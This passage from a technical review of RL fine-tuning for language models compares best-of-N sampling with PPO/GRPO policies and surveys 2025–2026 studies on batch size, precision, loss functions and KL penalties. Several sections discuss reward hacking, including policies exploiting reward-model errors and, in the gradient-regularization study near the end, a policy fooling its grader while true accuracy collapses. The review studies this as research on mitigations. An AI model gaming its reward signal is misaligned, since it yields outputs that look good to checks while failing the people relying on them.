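This value is exact if no two answers tie. Ties can only lower it, so in general it is an upper bound, as in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a simpler but looser bound, $\log N$.

The table also shows the reward gain from best-of-N, in standard deviations of the SFT model's scores, assuming those scores follow a normal distribution. The last column gives $\sqrt{2K}$, the largest gain any policy could make at the same KL divergence $K$.

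| N | KL divergence | Reward gain from best-of-N | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Best-of-N gets more than 90% of the possible gain in every row. This fits the main theorem of *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, that best-of-N and the optimal policy under a KL limit become the same as N grows. A KL divergence of 3.17 is small for a trained policy. It is about 0.006 per token over a 500-token answer, while the policies of Wolf and colleagues passed a KL divergence of 200 in their first round.

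At Zhipu, therefore, a policy close to the SFT model could have matched best-of-N, but training did not find it. The reward model could pick out better answers from a fixed model's output, so a failure to recognize them can't explain the gap. Its scores may still have misdirected training later, once the policy's answers had moved away from those in the reward model's training data.

Best-of-N also has the advantage of applying the reward model to up to 64 complete attempts at the test question itself. A trained policy must answer without the reward model, using what it learned from other questions. The KL formula shows that a suitable distribution of answers exists, but a network may not be able to learn it from the training prompts.

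The Zhipu comparison has two smaller problems. First, Hou and colleagues sampled the best-of-N answers at a temperature of 0.9 but evaluated the trained policies greedily. Second, N is the number of attempts at each test question for best-of-N, but the number of attempts at each training prompt for the policy. A policy trained with four responses per prompt could do better than best-of-4 because it learns from many rounds.

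Hou and colleagues report only accuracy for best-of-N. Comparing rewards as well would help identify the cause. If the policy's answers earned less reward than the best-of-N answers, the optimizer would be falling short, but if they earned more reward and were less accurate, the policy would be exploiting the reward model.

### Sampling more responses per prompt

Hou and colleagues used PPO to train policies with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt. Accuracy generally improved with more responses, mostly between 1 and 4. Gains were smaller from 8 to 16, especially on MATH and LiveCodeBench. Going from 4 to 16 responses meant generating four times as much text, but it raised the average over five benchmarks by only 0.7 points with the 9B reward model and 0.1 with the 32B one. Hou and colleagues recommend about 4 or 8 responses.

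Noise in the baseline offers a partial explanation for the early levelling off. If training compares each answer with the mean of the other $M-1$ answers to the same prompt, the variance of the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}(r)\left(1 + \frac{1}{M-1}\right).$$

Going from two responses to four cuts this variance by a third, from four to eight by 14%, and from eight to 16 by 7%.

Zhipu's reward normalization may also have exaggerated the gains up to four responses, because it doesn't work properly with only one or two. With one response, the formula divides zero by zero, so that run can't have used it as written. With two, the better response always gets the same normalized reward, no matter how much higher its original reward was.

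More responses did not raise the score on every benchmark. With 16 responses, the score fell significantly on AlignBench, which tests how well a model follows people's preferences. The smaller reward model also did better there than the larger one, which Hou and colleagues suspect had overfitted noise in the preference data. The training reward rose faster with more responses, so the policy trained with 16 may have started over-optimizing sooner. If so, extra sampling improves performance on tasks where the reward is accurate and worsens it on the others.

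The Zhipu sweep can't separate the effect of more responses per prompt from the effect of a larger batch, because the batch grew with the number of responses. Khatri and colleagues separated them by holding the total batch at 768 responses and varying the number per prompt from 8 to 32. The learning curves hardly changed. However, their rewards came from a verifier, and they did not test fewer than eight responses per prompt, the range where Zhipu saw the largest gains.

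### Numerical precision and the loss function

Khatri and colleagues then tested many other parts of the recipe and used the saturating formula to compare them. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The starting recipe resembled GRPO without a KL penalty.

One of the largest effects came from rounding. The system generates answers with one program and computes updates with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratio $\rho$ that PPO and GRPO clip. If the generating program assigns a token 0.100 and the training program 0.104, $\rho$ is 1.04 before the policy has changed. With a clipping limit of 0.2, the rounding error uses up a fifth of the allowed change. Computing the output layer in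 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% of held-out problems solved.

Changing the loss function also raised the ceiling. The clipped loss of PPO and GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it reaches the limit. An alternative called CISPO limits only the weight on the token, which gives the gradient

$$\min(\rho,\varepsilon_{\max})\,A\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

For small policy changes, CISPO's gradient matches that of the clipped loss, but it never drops to zero. CISPO and GSPO, a loss that computes a single ratio for the whole answer, reached much higher ceilings than the clipped loss. The clipped loss's ceiling first rose and then fell as the upper limit increased, while CISPO gave about the same results with limits of 4, 5 and 8.

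Zhipu's PPO and GRPO both used clipping, which may have made them level off at lower performance than other losses would allow. But clipping starts over with each batch, so it seems more likely to slow a policy's improvement than to stop it.

The estimated ceilings are uncertain. Khatri and colleagues tested individual changes in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. A run with the parameters of their final recipe would have made only about 70% of its eventual gain by 4,000 GPU-hours. The starting recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so longer runs could not confirm its ceiling.

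They then combined the best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, and undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the ceilings were now within two points of each other, which is their margin of error. Going back to lower precision made little difference on the eight-billion-parameter model, though higher precision still helped on the larger Llama 4 Scout. Going back to the clipped loss left the ceiling about the same but slowed learning, lowering the exponent $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. The original recipe probably had a weakness that any of several changes could fix, so the gains from the separate changes cannot simply be added together.

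Khatri and colleagues conclude that the order of problems and the way of normalizing advantages mainly affect speed. In a separate short test, dropping problems that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time did raise the ceiling. Their three kinds of normalization, including GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, performed about equally well. That result may not hold with a learned reward model, which can give two answers nearly equal scores, because GRPO would magnify the small difference. This problem doesn't arise with rewards of +1 and −1, since two answers either tie exactly or differ by the full amount.

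*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 910 much smaller runs across 13 settings, which varied the learning rate, normalization, KL penalty, optimizer and model size. The curve relating results to the number of successful groups of answers kept its slope in ten settings, and most changes only shifted the number of groups needed. The curve was steeper with a very strong KL penalty and flatter with a simpler optimizer. The smallest models had 1.3 million parameters, and the fitted pattern failed to predict results at new model sizes, so it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

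### Batch size and the 7,400-step run

Some changes did raise the ceiling of the combined recipe. The table gives the values Khatri and colleagues fitted, where $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the eventual gain.

| Setting | $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 answers per step, 16 per prompt | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 512 answers per step | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
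| 2,048 answers per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 768 answers per step, 8 per prompt | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 |
| 768 answers per step, 32 per prompt | 2,936 | 2.07 | 0.595 |
| Longer answers allowed (about 32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and batches of 2,048 answers each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but both made learning much slower. If the policy starts by solving 25% of problems, the fitted curves put the larger batch behind the standard one until about 40,000 GPU-hours. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the larger batch has reached only about 40%, compared with 57% for the standard batch, so a developer comparing the two at that point would choose the standard batch despite its lower ceiling.

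With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks also stagnated early while the policy kept improving on held-out problems from its own training collection, a pattern much like Zhipu's. These runs used no learned reward model, so a rising training measure and flat benchmarks do not by themselves prove that a policy is exploiting errors in its reward. Zhipu's PPO runs used 128 answers per gradient step with one response per prompt, 512 with four, and 2,048 with 16. Larger batches might have helped some of them, but the gain from four to 16 responses was small.

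A batch of 2,048 answers gave much better benchmark results than a batch of 768, but not by preserving entropy, which fell almost identically per step with both.

Khatri and colleagues used the larger batch for their longest run, which trained the eight-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and took 100,000 GPU-hours. Zhipu's single pass took about 1,560 steps, and ByteDance's longest runs took about 4,000. The results of Khatri's run stayed close to a curve fitted to its first half. If each batch held 128 problems with 16 answers each, the policy in that run went through its problems about 18 times. (One sentence in the paper gives the batch as 2,048 prompts, which would make it about 290 times.) A policy can evidently keep learning for thousands of steps from a limited pool of problems.

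This finding transfers only partly to RLHF with a learned reward model. The verifier in these experiments could make mistakes, but it did not grow less reliable as the policy moved away from the SFT model. With a flawed reward model, a better optimizer may only lead the policy to exploit the flaws sooner. The curves also show success on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, whereas the Zhipu results come from separate benchmarks. Still, rounding errors affect the ratio $\rho$ whatever the source of the reward, so the precision fix could help in RLHF too.

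Khatri and colleagues also found that performance can decline without reward hacking. When 10% to 15% of answers hit the length limit, training usually became unstable, and performance did not recover without intervention. Their combined recipe kept cut-off answers below 5% for most of the run. Hou and colleagues saw answers grow longer during training, especially with GRPO, but they don't report how many reached the limit.

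### Stalled runs that improved again

A stronger test is to change the recipe after a policy has stopped improving and see whether it improves again. Researchers at NVIDIA did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ProRL, their method for long runs. The model trained on checkable tasks in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. ProRL periodically updates the reference model for the KL penalty and drops prompts on which every answer earns the same reward. The model still reached a plateau after about 3,000 steps.

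*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025; not the Liu who wrote the RLHF survey) continued from that point in two separate runs, one with ProRL's 16 answers per prompt and the other with 512.

| Continuation | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Coding | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the plateau) | 0 | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 answers per prompt | 225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
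| 16 answers per prompt | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 answers per prompt | 134 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 answers per prompt | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 answers, mathematics and logic scores rose slightly and then slipped. With 512, mathematics, coding and logic scores all kept rising, but gained only 1.3, 2.2 and 1.8 points respectively. After about 140 hours of training with each method, 512 answers scored 0.33 points higher in a paired test on more than 10,000 problems. This difference is very unlikely to come from the sampling of test problems. But each method had only one run, so the paired test doesn't account for variation between runs, which is often larger than a third of a point.

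Larger groups make better use of very hard and very easy prompts. If the policy solves a problem 0.5% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no correct answer in 92% of rounds, compared with 8% for a group of 512. Liu and colleagues report that after they filtered out uniform groups, 62% of answers remained with 512 answers per prompt, compared with 41% with 16. Their hardware also generated answers about twice as fast in large groups.

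They also offer a theoretical explanation. One update always shifts probability toward the correct tokens that the policy sampled and away from the wrong ones, but it can also lower the probability of correct tokens that the policy did not sample. For a token with probability $p$, the expected size of this side effect depends on $p^2(1-p)^N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows. In both the argument and its supporting simulation, every token is simply right or wrong. In real training, the reward depends on the whole answer, and a token can be right in one answer and wrong in another.

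The experiment also changed the batch size and the learning rate. Each step used 128 prompts instead of 512, but the total number of answers per step (the batch size) rose eightfold, from 8,192 to 65,536. Liu and colleagues increased the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, making it about 2.8 times higher. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the number of answers per prompt made little difference when the total was fixed, but a larger total raised the ceiling. The larger batch may therefore account for much of the gain from 512 answers, though Khatri and colleagues tested at most 32 per prompt.

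A learning rate that shrinks during training can also create an apparent plateau. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics using GRPO and a gradually falling learning rate. Accuracy stopped rising early. When they restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, accuracy, scored without regard to answer format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Their figures are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests that the test had only 120 problems. If so, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors when the two scores are treated as independent, though a paired comparison might make it more certain.

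Du and colleagues also tracked features inside the model and found that 86% of the change in features that training strengthened came in the first 50 steps. These features mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. Reasoning improved more slowly. Early gains can therefore be fast because the model is learning a format, and the slower growth that follows can look like a plateau. A falling learning rate can't explain the flat curves at Zhipu, where the rate was constant.

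### The KL penalty and learning rate with a learned reward model

Some of the 2026 studies changed the recipe but kept a learned reward model. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama3-8B using the REINFORCE variant that NVIDIA had favored, with several strengths of KL penalty. With a weak KL penalty or none, reward rose quickly at first, but the answers grew longer and clipping affected more of the update. Replacing the clipping with a smooth penalty on policy changes made reward rise more slowly and steadily and kept answer lengths stable. These measurements of reward and training behavior do not show whether the answers were better.

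The same study tested how many updates GRPO could take from one round of answers. Splitting a round into as many as eight batches of fresh answers did not make training collapse, but reusing the same answers about eight times made it unstable. Zhipu's eight steps per round are within the safe range if training used each answer once. With four passes over each answer, however, splitting the round into more batches could still cause a collapse.

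The learning rate can't be raised very far to make up for slow progress. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) reports that RLHF often becomes unstable near a rate of $10^{-5}$. At that rate, entropy fluctuated much more than at lower ones, and models trained with a separate reward for each token drifted furthest from the SFT model. Khatri and colleagues used a rate 20 times lower, $5\times10^{-7}$, though the two setups are too different for a direct comparison.

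*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of varying the KL penalty over time on a summarization task. A penalty that weakened during training worked better than a constant one, and periodically moving the penalty's reference model to the current policy worked better than both. This agrees with an earlier study by the same lead author, where moving the reference model brought most of the gain, probably by letting the policy move further from the SFT model.

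Ackermann and colleagues give a further reason why moving the reference helps. They argue that a policy exploiting a reward model often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change to an answer causes a large change in its score. Suppose two answers are so similar that their true quality differs by at most 0.5 points, but the reward model scores them more than three points apart. In their analysis, such pairs add at least

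$$2\big(\sigma(3)-\sigma(0.5)\big)^2 \approx 0.22$$

times their share of all pairs to the reward model's average loss. If a tenth of the pairs are like this, the loss is at least 0.02 higher than it would be with accurate scores. Moving the reference led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

They then favored flat regions directly, by subtracting a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient:

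$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2.$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\phi$ is the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. Policies trained with this penalty won more comparisons judged by a GPT model than policies trained with the usual KL penalty. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, a small language model graded the answers. Without the new penalty, the size of the gradient jumped as the policy began to fool the grader, and true accuracy collapsed. Accuracy stayed higher when the penalty was used.

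The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, which text does not, and it covers only sharp errors. A reward model that overrates every long answer by a similar amount would give a flat region that is still wrong. Even so, the experiments suggest that changing the optimizer can reduce the damage from reward errors, so a gain from a new recipe does not prove that the reward model was accurate.
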